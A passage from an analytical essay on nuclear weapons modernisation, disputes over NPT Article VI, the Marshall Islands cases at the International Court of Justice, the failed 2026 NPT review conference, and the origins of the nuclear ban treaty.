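Most of the Russian increase comes from the researchers revising their estimate of how many warheads Russia keeps for shorter-range weapons. The other four nuclear-armed states have about 510 warheads between them. Arsenals have become harder to estimate since New START expired, because the treaty supplied official data on American and Russian deployments.

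### Replacing, improving and adding weapons

The United States plans to replace its land-based missiles, its missile submarines and its B-2 bombers. It intends to build at least 12 Columbia-class submarines to replace 14 older ones. Russia has nearly finished replacing its Soviet-era strategic weapons, and Britain is building four Dreadnought-class submarines to replace its current four. Replacement alone would let the five keep their arsenals for longer without enlarging them.

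The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) estimates that American nuclear forces will cost $946 billion over ten years. That includes $460 billion for modernisation and a further $129 billion for possible overruns. The estimate excludes a large recent increase in the cost of Sentinel, the new land-based missile, which Kristensen and Korda describe as at least four years late and about 81 per cent over its original budget.

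The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on their nuclear weapons in 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026). ICAN campaigns against the weapons, but its figure of $69.2 billion for the United States is close to the $65.9 billion that the Congressional Budget Office projected for that fiscal year. Middle East Online's *US leads record rise in spending on nuclear arsenals* gives ICAN's figure for China as $13.5 billion, which is harder to check because China publishes no nuclear budget.

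States seldom replace a weapon with an identical one. The American B61-12 bomb, which has replaced older bombs in Europe, has a guided tail that makes it more accurate, so it can destroy a target with a smaller explosion and less fallout. Defenders can call this more humane, but critics can answer that a president might be more willing to use the bomb. France's newest submarine missile, the M51.3, probably has a longer range than its predecessor and is better able to get through missile defences. Russia is testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed torpedo, neither of which replaces a Soviet weapon.

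Official language makes such improvements hard to separate from upkeep. The Congressional Budget Office's *Approaches for Managing the Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2017 to 2046* gives the Pentagon's definitions, in which "sustainment" means gradual upgrades to a system, which may add capability, and "modernization" means refurbishing the whole system or producing a new version. A government could therefore make a weapon more capable under either heading.

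China, Britain and France have gone further and decided to have more warheads, or to allow themselves more:

- China has the fastest-growing arsenal. SIPRI's estimate for January 2023 was 410 warheads, about a third fewer than now. China has also built three large fields of missile silos, and the Pentagon says it has loaded more than 100 missiles into them. It already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than Russia or the United States, though it probably keeps nearly all its warheads in storage.
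- Britain had planned to reduce its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. In 2021 Boris Johnson's government instead raised the ceiling from 225 to 260 and said it would stop publishing the size of the operational stockpile. According to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a regularly updated count by the Federation of American Scientists, the planned reduction apparently never happened. The stockpile has probably not grown yet either.
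- France had about 290 warheads when President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that he had ordered an increase. He also said that France would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal, as SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports. France had already announced two more squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft by 2035, which would probably double the number it has.

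The United States may also enlarge its arsenal. It is developing a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, which Kristensen and Korda say violates a 1992 American pledge. Depending on the choice of warhead, the missile could lead to the first significant increase in the American stockpile since 1996. The United States also has 1,930 usable warheads in storage, and now that New START has expired, no treaty prevents it from loading some of them onto missiles.

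### The charge that modernisation breaks Article VI

Article VI does not mention modernisation, so critics rely on its duty to negotiate in good faith, which they say rules out acts that defeat the purpose of the negotiations. The US Air Force expects the Sentinel missile to serve until 2075, and the navy expects the Columbia submarines to serve into the 2080s. A government that buys such weapons is planning for disarmament to fail for more than a century after the treaty entered into force.

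Two British lawyers, Rabinder Singh and Christine Chinkin, made a version of this argument in 2005, when Britain was considering whether to replace Trident. They advised the campaign group Peacerights that doing so would probably breach Article VI. The charge became easier to make in 2021, because Britain was planning for more warheads as well as newer submarines. The UN Secretary-General's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, said that the higher warhead ceiling was contrary to Britain's obligations under Article VI.

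The nuclear-weapon states have accepted something close to a standard on this point. In the agreed part of the 2010 review conference's final document, all parties recognised that non-nuclear-weapon states had "legitimate interests" in seeing the five constrain the improvement of their weapons and stop developing advanced new types. Recognising those interests does not commit the five to satisfying them, so the passage does not prohibit the W93, the first new American warhead design since the Cold War. But it does make it difficult for the United States to claim that the design is of no legitimate concern to other states.

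Non-nuclear-weapon states have objected to modernisation in different ways. For many years Myanmar has sponsored a General Assembly resolution urging the nuclear-weapon states to immediately stop improving and producing warheads. When Johnson raised Britain's warhead ceiling, Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, accused him of "utter hypocrisy" for expressing concern about Iran's nuclear programme on the same day. Zarif had an obvious interest in changing the subject, but his example was a good one. The states that negotiated the 2017 ban treaty wrote in its preamble that modernisation wasted economic and human resources, an objection that does not depend on Article VI.

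Kristensen and colleagues are more careful than some of these critics. They say that the nuclear-armed states' plans to keep large arsenals indefinitely conflict with the treaty's "objective and spirit", but they do not call the plans illegal. No international court has ruled on whether the plans are illegal, although one country tried to get a ruling.

### The Marshall Islands cases

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. On 24 April 2014 the islands, by then an independent state with about 50,000 people, filed applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states. They asked the Court to declare that each state had broken its duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament and to order it to comply within a year, but did not ask for compensation.

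Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, which allows one state to sue another without the other's consent to that case. The other six had to consent, and none did. The Court therefore never had a case before it against the United States or Russia, which have by far the largest arsenals.

The Marshall Islands based its claim against Britain on Article VI of the NPT and on customary law, which binds states through their general practice even if they have not signed a treaty. India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so its claims against them relied on customary law alone. It said Britain had opposed General Assembly resolutions calling for disarmament negotiations and was improving its nuclear forces to keep them indefinitely. It also accused India and Pakistan of enlarging their arsenals.

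The Court dismissed all three cases on 5 October 2016, on the grounds that no legal dispute had existed when the islands filed them. The majority held that a dispute exists only if the respondent state was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the applicant opposed its position. The islands' best evidence was a speech they gave two months before they sued, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, that Britain did not attend. They said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. The majority found this too general, because the islands had not named any state or said what conduct was unlawful.

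The judges upheld this objection by nine votes to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases. In the British case they split eight to eight, and the president, Ronny Abraham of France, upheld it with his casting vote. Several dissenting judges thought the majority had invented a formal test that earlier applicants did not have to pass. They had a point, since Britain must have known before the islands sued that they disagreed with it about disarmament.

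All eight judges who sided with Britain, including one from each of the five nuclear-weapon states, came from nuclear-armed states or countries under American nuclear protection. Judges at the Court do not represent their governments, and the Australian and Slovak judges, whose countries are also American allies, voted against Britain. Even so, the result would probably not have reassured a government that already suspected the nuclear powers of making rules for themselves.

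The Slovak judge, Peter Tomka, thought that there was a dispute but that the Court could not decide it. In his view, the Court could not properly judge whether one state had failed to negotiate without examining the conduct of the states it had to negotiate with, and most of those were absent from the case. This reasoning would make Article VI hard to enforce in court, because any one of the five nuclear powers could protect them all by staying away.

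In principle the islands could have written Britain a letter of complaint and sued again. In February 2017, however, Britain changed its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear-weapon states have also consented and are taking part. Later that year an American appeals court rejected the islands' separate lawsuit against the United States, holding that American courts could not enforce Article VI. Britain can argue that it should not have to answer alone for a shared duty, but the Court did not find that Britain had done its part.

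### How well the nuclear powers' replies stand up

When the British government proposed new submarines in 2006, it argued correctly that the NPT set no timetable for disarmament and did not prohibit states from renewing their existing weapons. Building a weapon does not prove bad faith either, because a government can give it up in a later agreement. Under the INF Treaty, the United States scrapped missiles it had first deployed only a few years earlier.

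This reply would be stronger if the five were negotiating. The World Court said in 1996 that they must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, but at the 2026 review conference they resisted even committing to begin them. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove from the draft final document specific commitments on reducing the number and role of their weapons. The last version called only for "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control discussions. An order for submarines is weak evidence of bad faith on its own, but it is much stronger evidence when the same government is not negotiating and is trying to keep specific commitments out of the text.

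Nuclear powers also point out how far their arsenals have shrunk. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the world had about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and 12,187 at the start of 2026. This reduction is a real achievement, but most of it took place in the 1990s. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in the year to January 2026, although this includes the correction to the Russian estimate.

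The decline also does not excuse a state that has changed direction. At the 2000 review conference, the five accepted that disarmament measures should be irreversible. Britain then announced a lower cap on its warheads, did not reach it, and set a higher one. The commitment was political, so Britain probably broke no law, but this was a clear reversal.

The argument for replacing ageing weapons is stronger than critics often admit. As long as states have nuclear weapons, everyone has an interest in those weapons being reliable. British submarine patrols reportedly lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s and have recently lasted 150 to 200, because delays in replacing and repairing the fleet have left too few boats available. Kristensen and Korda say this may have contributed to operating errors and accidents. The Congressional Budget Office warns that the United States may not be able to extend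 the life of some of its delivery systems any further.

But age does not explain why France needs more warheads, since it justifies only replacement. Even replacement may be less urgent than governments suggest. Because Sentinel is late, the United States now expects to keep its current Minuteman III missiles until at least 2050 instead of the mid-2030s. Kristensen and Korda also report that the US government dismissed apparently workable and much cheaper alternatives before it approved Sentinel.

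The last common reply is that rivals are building weapons too. This is true, and a government that stopped alone would risk its citizens' safety. American advocates of a larger force point to China's new missiles. China seems to want an arsenal that could survive a first strike, and President Trump's planned Golden Dome missile defence system would give it a reason to want more warheads. Britain cited new technological and doctrinal threats to justify its higher ceiling, but did not explain in any detail why 225 warheads were too few to meet them.

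If each government can justify its programme by pointing to someone else's, they are in an arms race, and Article VI requires them to negotiate an end to it. Rivalry is therefore a poor reason for refusing to negotiate, although it is a fair reason for not disarming alone. Rivalry is also only part of why states modernise. Kristensen and Korda think the wish to be able to strike back after an attack is perhaps the main reason, but they also mention the attraction of new capabilities and the influence of corporate lobbyists. A custodian that claims to act for everyone would find those last two reasons harder to defend.

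### The dispute between China and the United States

The nuclear-weapon states have also made this charge against one another. In the opening American statement at the 2026 conference, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw criticised China's build-up. He said that all five states had responsibilities under Article VI and that the United States had therefore proposed talks including all of them.

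According to Flatoff and Kimball, China's Sun Xiaobo replied on 29 April that "one certain country" was exaggerating threats from others as a pretext for spending trillions of dollars on modernisation. He said that this country had the largest arsenal and so could not pass its "special and primary responsibilities" to others, and that China had no interest in the talks.

Sun did not mention Russia's arsenal, which is larger than America's by most estimates. But he had a good case about the United States, which has six times as many usable warheads as China. SIPRI notes that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has now. The United States argues that China's arsenal is growing while the American one has been stable, and that Article VI binds every party. Both governments could quote the same sentence from the UN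 General Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament, which said that all the nuclear-weapon states, and in particular those with the most important arsenals, bear "a special responsibility".

China uses the size of the American arsenal to avoid discussing the growth of its own. The Straits Times reported that, before the conference, China's foreign ministry said the country kept its nuclear strength "at the minimum level required by national security" and would never take part in a nuclear arms race. China has not said what that minimum is, and it must have been lower when China had 410 warheads, so other states cannot check its arsenal against the promise.

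The Western complaint that China is secretive about its nuclear arsenal is fair, but the United States has also withheld information about its own. In 2025 the head of the American delegation, Paul Watzlavick, contrasted "China's opaque nuclear weapons build-up" with his own country's openness, as Kuramitsu and colleagues report. He said, correctly, that the United States had released the size of its stockpile twice in four years. The Biden administration made both releases, after Trump's first administration had stopped publishing the figure.

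In 2022 Britain, France and the United States told the NPT parties that responsible nuclear powers should be open about modernisation. Britain had stopped publishing figures on its arsenal in 2021, and in March 2026 France said it would do the same. The following month NATO accused China of expanding its arsenal "without transparency". Macron had openly announced an increase in France's own arsenal, which NATO's Boris Ruge defended as a "measured, reasonable, and transparent response" to the threats the alliance faces. But if France will not say how many warheads it has, nobody else can judge whether the increase was measured.

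Russia called the French plan "highly destabilising", though Russia has about fifteen times as many usable warheads as France. Some non-nuclear-weapon states reacted differently. Germany wants to supplement American nuclear protection with French and British arrangements, and Macron says that several other European countries are interested in joining. For them, a larger French arsenal may make France a more valuable ally. This gives France some recognition, but from states that expect its protection, whereas a claim to stewardship is addressed to everyone, including countries that France does not intend to defend.

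It is much harder to believe that the five are managing the danger together when they accuse each other of causing it. Washington treats China's secretive build-up as irresponsible, and Beijing says the same of the United States modernising its very large arsenal. A non-nuclear-weapon state can agree with both and conclude that neither should be trusted. Each may still keep the support of its friends, since NATO's members signed the statement against China and many other governments share China's view of the United States.

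They did agree at the conference on keeping specific disarmament commitments out of the draft. When the meeting failed, the New Agenda Coalition said in a statement Ireland published on its behalf that it would have expected "more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon States". It asked all of them for leadership and did not take sides between Washington and Beijing.

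## Protest inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The New Agenda Coalition made that complaint at an NPT review conference. The parties hold one about every five years, usually for four weeks in New York, to judge how well they have kept the treaty and agree on what to do next. Non-nuclear-weapon states use these conferences to confront the five nuclear-weapon states about conduct that has angered them since the last one, such as abandoning a treaty, making a nuclear threat or raising a limit on warheads.

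### How consensus limits the critics

Delegates prepare for each conference at shorter meetings in the preceding years. At the conference, committees discuss disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear energy, and the president tries to combine the results in a final document. The rules allow a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but the parties have never adopted a final document that way and instead rely on consensus, which means no party objects.

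All 191 parties can therefore speak, propose wording and refuse to agree, but a veto is much less useful to non-nuclear-weapon states seeking disarmament than to the nuclear-weapon states. A non-nuclear-weapon state can reject a weak document, but it cannot secure a new disarmament commitment unless all five nuclear-weapon states accept it. If the conference fails, a nuclear-weapon state that wants to keep its arsenal can do so without taking on new duties.

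The critics want the five nuclear powers' own agreement so they can quote it later. They far outnumber the five and could try to outvote them, but a nuclear power could easily disown a commitment it had voted against. The UN General Assembly already passes resolutions every year that nuclear powers vote against.

A government that lets an arms treaty lapse or orders more warheads may not have broken any law. Its critics instead point to a commitment it accepted at an earlier conference, such as the principle of irreversibility, argue that the new act contradicts it, and ask the government to reaffirm it. In April 2026 the New Agenda Coalition (2026) asked the conference to reaffirm the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010 "without qualification". It also wanted the treaty's five nuclear powers to report in enough detail for others to compare them, and suggested targets, indicators and deadlines.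 If a nuclear power agreed, its next breach would be easier to prove. If it refused, other states could reasonably suspect that it no longer meant the original promise and that its earlier lapses were deliberate.

### From 2005 to 2022

In 2005 the United States would not stand by the commitments of 2000 and did not want the agenda to mention them. It preferred to discuss North Korea's withdrawal and Iran's secret nuclear work, which had come to light in 2002. Egypt insisted that the decisions of 1995 and 2000 were the starting point, and Iran resisted being singled out. Delegates did not agree on an agenda until the second week, which left the committees little more than a week for substantive discussion. The conference ended without agreed conclusions.

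Egypt and Iran shared responsibility with the United States for the meeting's failure because they helped use up the time. But the conduct of the nuclear custodians was a large part of the cause. Delegates were arguing about whether a promise made at one conference still counted at the next, and a state that had made the promise said it did not.

The 2010 conference went much better. In April 2009 President Obama had said in Prague that the United States would seek a world without nuclear weapons. He and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in the same city less than four weeks before the conference opened, and on the opening day the United States published the size of its stockpile. The parties agreed on a 64-point action plan, and the five nuclear-weapon states repeated their undertaking to eliminate their arsenals. Elbahtimy (2026) recalls in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*,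 an eyewitness account of the 2026 conference, that the hall broke into spontaneous applause in 2010. The Vienna Group of Ten, made up of mostly Western non-nuclear-weapon states, was still citing the action plan in 2024.

The 2010 review conference is the best evidence in the series that nuclear powers can regain some recognition as custodians by behaving better, but its outcome has other possible explanations. The US Senate had not yet approved New START, so delegates were responding to a change of direction rather than to results. The final document also promised a 2012 conference on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, which probably mattered at least as much to Egypt as anything Obama had said.

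The recovery was also only partial. The five nuclear-weapon states had a better reputation in 2010 than in 2005, but they were no more willing to accept dates. An early draft in 2010 proposed that they begin consultations by 2011 and that a conference in 2014 consider a road map to disarmament. They rejected this timetable and agreed only to report on their progress in 2014.

The promised meeting on the Middle East did not take place in 2012, and disagreement over it caused the 2015 review conference to fail. The United States, joined by Britain and Canada, rejected a plan for the UN Secretary-General to convene it by March 2016. The American delegation blamed Egypt and other Arab states for insisting on unworkable conditions. The custodians' conduct contributed indirectly, because the United States, Britain and Russia had sponsored the 1995 resolution on the zone and had achieved little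 in the twenty years since. But the quarrel was mainly about Israel, which is not a party to the treaty, so the failure is weaker evidence of how other states judged the arsenals of the five nuclear powers that are.

In 2022 Russia alone blocked agreement, objecting to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Of all these failures, this one is the easiest to blame on a custodian's misconduct, since the dispute was over Russia's own seizure of a civilian plant in a country that had given up nuclear weapons. Elbahtimy thinks that the disputes of 2015 and 2022 hid widespread disappointment with weak drafts. If so, the other nuclear powers benefited from the blame placed on Russia.

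Bad conduct does not always prevent agreement. *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, points to the 1985 conference. Nuclear arsenals were then close to their Cold War peak, and Israel had destroyed an Iraqi reactor that was open to international inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union still set aside their differences and cooperated on a final document. A conference's success therefore depends on what the leading nuclear powers want from it as well as on how other states judge their behaviour.

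### What the five removed in 2026

The 2026 conference ran from 27 April to 22 May under Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN. He circulated a first draft early, at the start of the second week, and aimed for a short text that stuck to principles. Going through it line by line did not work, and *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that delegates spent two full sessions on the preamble of one version without finishing it. Viet then began cutting. Flatoff and Kimball report that the draft shrank from 13 pages in the first version to eight in the fifth and last.

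Much of what he cut concerned the duties of the nuclear-weapon states. The comparison below draws on *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) and *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026). Rauf, a former IAEA official who has attended these meetings since 1987, gives an angry but detailed account.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
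|---|---|---|
| New START | Regret at its suspension and a request to keep to its limits | No mention |
| Possession | Extending the NPT indefinitely does not mean possessing the weapons indefinitely | No mention |
| Modernisation | Criticism of improving and enlarging arsenals | No criticism |
| Preventing nuclear war | Agreed measures, including the lowest feasible levels of alert | Voluntary measures |
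| Human control | Human control over nuclear weapons at all times | Discussions on the risks and benefits of new technologies |
| Humanitarian harm | The consequences of using nuclear weapons | The consequences of nuclear war |
| Reports by the five | An open session on each state's report at every review conference | Private discussion in the next review cycle only |

Not all five wanted all of these changes. Rauf says that only Russia opposed the wording on artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems, while it was mainly the United States that objected to the references to New START. Russia and Western governments pressed to narrow the humanitarian wording. Viet also dropped some paragraphs because he thought no wording could resolve the differences.

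But according to Kimball, the five did work together to remove any call for them to begin disarmament negotiations or even hold urgent discussions. In the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), he also accuses them of "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" against non-nuclear-weapon states. A notice for a talk at Princeton's programme on science and global security (SGS) also mentions reports that nuclear-armed states and their allies pressed others to retract statements. Neither account names the states that were pressured, so this charge is harder to assess than the deletions.

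The call for negotiations was the hardest deletion for the five to defend, because Article VI already requires them to pursue them. In a statement on 1 May, the United States (2026) called that article "unambiguous" and said, "This is not an aspiration." Three weeks later it would not accept a document asking it to begin negotiations. The treaty binds the five whether or not a conference repeats it, so the document would have added nothing to their legal duties. They presumably objected because critics would have quoted the new text against them.

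Accounts differ on how the final draft treated the older promises. Kimball says it would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Rauf, who compared the last versions paragraph by paragraph, says the parties would merely have "recalled" them. If Rauf is right, the critics would have lost ground even if the conference had succeeded.

The five nuclear powers also disagreed about how far they should answer to the other states. In *Statement by the United States to the NPT Review Conference*, the American delegate Yeaw (2026) had asked for "interactive discussion of national reports" by all five, and his government discussed its own report at a side event. When the main document failed, the United States proposed adopting the part on the review process separately. Japan supported this, but Chatham House reports that Russia, China and Iran blocked it. The United States was more willing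 to take questions than its rivals, although by then the draft had moved the questions into private session.

### The attacks on Iran's inspected facilities

A dispute over Iran ended the conference. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and Rauf records further strikes in February, March and April 2026. Iran is a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the sites were under IAEA safeguards, the inspections that Article III requires.

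A defender of the attacks could call them stewardship, because a responsible power should stop another state from getting the bomb. The American case against Iran was serious. Yeaw said that the IAEA had twice found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and that Iran had enriched uranium to a level with no credible civilian use and denied inspectors critical access to this material for nearly a year. France, Britain, Germany and Norway were also worried about Iran's record.

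But the attacks damaged the inspection system that the United States said it was defending. According to Rauf, they caused the IAEA to lose track of nuclear material in Iran and made the bombed sites impossible to inspect. A state under safeguards tells inspectors where its nuclear plants are. If a nuclear power may then bomb those plants, other governments have a reason to declare less. Kimball adds that President Trump had complicated the dispute in 2018 by withdrawing from the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme.

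Iran's own breaches made it harder for other states to blame the United States alone, much as Russia's missile had when the INF Treaty collapsed. Governments also judged the attacks largely by whose side they were on. Rauf complains that only non-Western delegations condemned the strikes on Iran, while European states sharply criticised Russia for endangering Ukrainian nuclear plants. A government that thinks nobody should attack an inspected nuclear site ought to have objected in both cases, even though Ukraine, unlike Iran, had not violated its safeguards agreement and Russia was occupying its territory.

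In the first draft, the conference noted "grave concerns" about the attacks on Iran's facilities and called for maximum restraint. The United States opposed this wording, and Viet removed it from the next version, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* (2026). The final draft did not mention the attacks, but a paragraph on safeguards ended with the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." The United States insisted on keeping it, and Iran refused to accept it.

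Iran objected to the sentence even though it had already promised in Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons. The word "never" went further than the treaty, which lets any party withdraw. The sentence also singled out Iran after Viet had removed references to other disputes, such as North Korea's weapons, and it would have appeared in a document that did not mention that another party had bombed Iran. In 2010 the United States had accepted a final document that did not accuse Iran by name.

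### Who stopped the agreement

A conference president can submit a draft for adoption and force any state that objects to do so in public. Viet told journalists that he had not submitted the draft because he had seen that there was no consensus, so "no one blocked consensus". Elbahtimy explains that this decision spared both the United States and Iran public blame.

The governments blamed each other anyway. According to the United Nations account of the closing meeting, the American representative said that his government had been ready to accept the final draft and that Iran had held the other members hostage. Iran's representative replied that two nuclear-armed states had attacked his country. He also called the refusal of the United States, Britain and France to eliminate their arsenals a "manifest violation" of their obligations. Iran had an obvious interest in talking about disarmament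 instead of its uranium, but many states without that interest made the same argument.

Chatham House calls the Iran conflict the primary cause of the failure, while Rauf sees it as a trigger for a deeper breakdown over disarmament. Chatham House is probably right about what stopped the agreement. Most non-nuclear-weapon states disliked the final draft, but little suggests they would have vetoed it, and Russia regretted that Viet had not put it forward. The custodians' conduct still contributed substantially to the failure, because the United States had taken part in the attacks and then refused to let the document mention them.

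The weakness on disarmament helps to explain why, as Elbahtimy noticed, many traditional supporters of the treaty did not much care whether the draft passed. It did not pass, and for the first time three conferences in a row had failed.

### A remark about the treaty's name

Rauf reports that at the end of the conference the United States cited the treaty's name and said it was "not the nuclear disarmament treaty". If an American delegate said this, it would suggest that one of the custodians no longer accepted its commitment under the treaty to pursue disarmament.

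No official record confirms the remark. The UN's account of the closing meeting, which is marked as unofficial, summarises the American speech at some length but does not include it. The page for that meeting on the UN's transcript service, United Nations' *(17th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), has no transcript. Rauf may well have quoted the delegate correctly, since he has long experience of these conferences and a summary can leave things out. But the remark is too poorly documented to be evidence of American policy.

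The written American statements, by contrast, express support for disarmament. On 29 April Yeaw told the conference that all nuclear-weapon states must negotiate in good faith on arms control and disarmament, and said that President Trump hoped for the eventual worldwide elimination of nuclear weapons. Two days after the conference ended, the State Department said that the United States remained "firmly committed" to the treaty's three pillars and listed disarmament first, according to the Russian news agency TASS (2026). The deletions, which several observers describe, are stronger evidence that the United States is neglecting disarmament than the one sentence that only Rauf reports.

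### Asking the custodians to perform

Most of the criticism at these conferences is conditional. On 30 April 2026 the New Agenda Coalition praised the treaty's "undeniable" role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but said that the five nuclear-weapon states had failed to advance disarmament and that the parties must restore the balance of the "Grand Bargain". It said the five had a "particular and special responsibility" and asked them for feasible steps, such as taking weapons off high alert. It also asked Russia and the United States to keep to the limits of New START until they had a new agreement.

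The coalition also dismissed the argument that disarmament must wait for better security conditions, calling it unconvincing and contrary to both history and the treaty's legal obligations. The historical record at least partly supports the coalition. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the NPT during the Vietnam War and agreed to scrap their INF missiles before the Cold War had ended.

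Part of the coalition's statement came closer to a categorical denial. The coalition said that nuclear weapons would pose a risk for as long as states kept them, which would be true of even the most careful custodian. Four of the coalition's six members have joined the 2017 ban treaty. Within the NPT, though, they still ask the five nuclear powers to keep their promises, perhaps because the five have accepted obligations under the NPT but none under the ban treaty.

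American allies made similar criticisms more gently. In Canada's *11th Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), delivered the same day, the delegate Thomas Fetz said that Canada expected states to respect their past commitments, and that the difficult security environment was itself a reason for progress on disarmament. Canada took this position even though it relies on NATO's nuclear protection and had helped to block the 2015 document. Ireland (2026), a neutral country, said more bluntly that the promise of Article VI was unfulfilled and "in retreat".

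Some delegates suspected that the five nuclear-weapon states no longer intended to keep their side of the bargain. Rauf quotes Malaysia as saying that they "seem to increasingly be trying to normalise their indefinite possession of nuclear weapons". South Africa reminded the conference that the 1995 extension had not given them a right to keep the weapons for ever. Viet had removed a sentence saying this from the draft, which probably strengthened the suspicion.

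After the failure, the New Agenda Coalition complained that the five nuclear powers had been inflexible and said that many non-nuclear-weapon states had shown "considerable flexibility". It did not threaten to leave the treaty or stop keeping its rules. In its *Statement of the Mexican Delegation at the Closing Plenary* (2026), Mexico regretted that the draft promised only dialogue among the nuclear powers and did not reaffirm their past commitments. It said that the non-nuclear-weapon states kept their obligations and would continue to, and demanded "the same level of compliance" from the five on disarmament.

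The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, gave the five nuclear-weapon states a sterner warning at the closing press conference. Lennon's UN news report, *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus, raising arms race*, quotes her as calling non-proliferation and disarmament "two sides of the same coin". She said it was "simply wrong" for the five to assume that other states would keep meeting their non-proliferation obligations if the five did not fulfil their own duty to disarm.

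This was a fair statement of what the bargain requires, but as a prediction it was harder to reconcile with what Mexico had just told the conference. The most committed critics want to preserve the treaty, and their own security would suffer if their neighbours began building bombs, so they cannot easily threaten to abandon it. A nuclear power that heard both speeches could conclude that it could continue neglecting Article VI, at least for now, and still rely on countries like Mexico to keep their promise.

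## The ban treaty and the rejection of every nuclear custodian

When Ireland, Mexico and South Africa asked the five nuclear-weapon states in 2026 to keep their side of the bargain, all three already belonged to a second treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), or ban treaty, under which no state may have nuclear weapons. It came out of four years of meetings that the nuclear powers mostly avoided.

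### From broken promises to the effects of a bomb

In the final document of the 2010 NPT conference, the parties expressed deep concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway then held a conference on those consequences in Oslo in March 2013, followed by Mexico in Nayarit in February 2014 and Austria in Vienna in December 2014. Attendance rose from 127 states in Oslo to 158 in Vienna. The five nuclear-weapon states stayed away from Oslo together, saying that the meeting would distract from practical disarmament work, but the United States and Britain attended the Vienna conference.

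At Oslo, relief agencies and scientists described what would follow a nuclear explosion in a populated area. The Norwegian chairman concluded that probably no state or international body could help the victims adequately. This applied to every government's bomb, however careful the government, whereas the usual complaint at NPT meetings was that the nuclear powers had broken their promises. A custodian claims to manage the danger for everyone. But if nobody could cope with a failure, care can only make one less likely, and countries that had no say would share the damage.

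The Mexican chairman at Nayarit called for a legally binding treaty and argued that states had eliminated other weapons only after outlawing them. Ten months later, at the end of the Vienna conference, Austria issued a pledge that other governments endorsed as the Humanitarian Pledge. Fihn (2022) recalled in *Address to the opening session of the First Meeting of States Parties* that the pledge called on states "to fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". The gap was the lack of a treaty banning nuclear weapons for every member, as treaties already did for biological and chemical weapons.

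More than 100 governments had endorsed the pledge by the end of the 2015 NPT conference. Austria had worded it as a way of carrying out Article VI, so governments could endorse it without saying whether they did so because they were tired of waiting for the treaty's five nuclear states to disarm or because they thought nobody should have nuclear weapons.

### The negotiation of 2017

In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to negotiate a ban. The negotiators followed the Assembly's rules, which allow voting, so no nuclear power could veto the text as it could at an NPT conference. All nine nuclear-armed states and nearly every country that relies on American nuclear protection stayed away. The only NATO member to take part was the Netherlands, whose parliament had insisted on it.

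The conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one. According to ASIL's *United Nations Conference Adopts Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. The Dutch government could not reconcile the text with its NATO commitments. Honduras provided the fiftieth ratification in October 2020, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

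The treaty was adopted by 122 votes to one, but nearly all the states that voted for it had already promised under the NPT never to acquire nuclear weapons, so they gave up very little by promising it again. They did risk displeasing the nuclear powers, which had lobbied against the negotiations.

### One rule for every state

Each party to the ban treaty promises never to develop, test, produce, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The table compares the treaty's terms with those of the NPT. The parties set the two time limits in the right-hand column at their first meeting, in 2022.

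| | NPT | Ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| States that may keep nuclear weapons | The five that tested before 1967 | None |
| Duty to disarm | To pursue negotiations | To destroy the weapons |
| Deadline | None | Ten years after joining, with a possible extension of up to five |
| Hosting an ally's weapons | Not mentioned | Prohibited, with removal within 90 days of joining |

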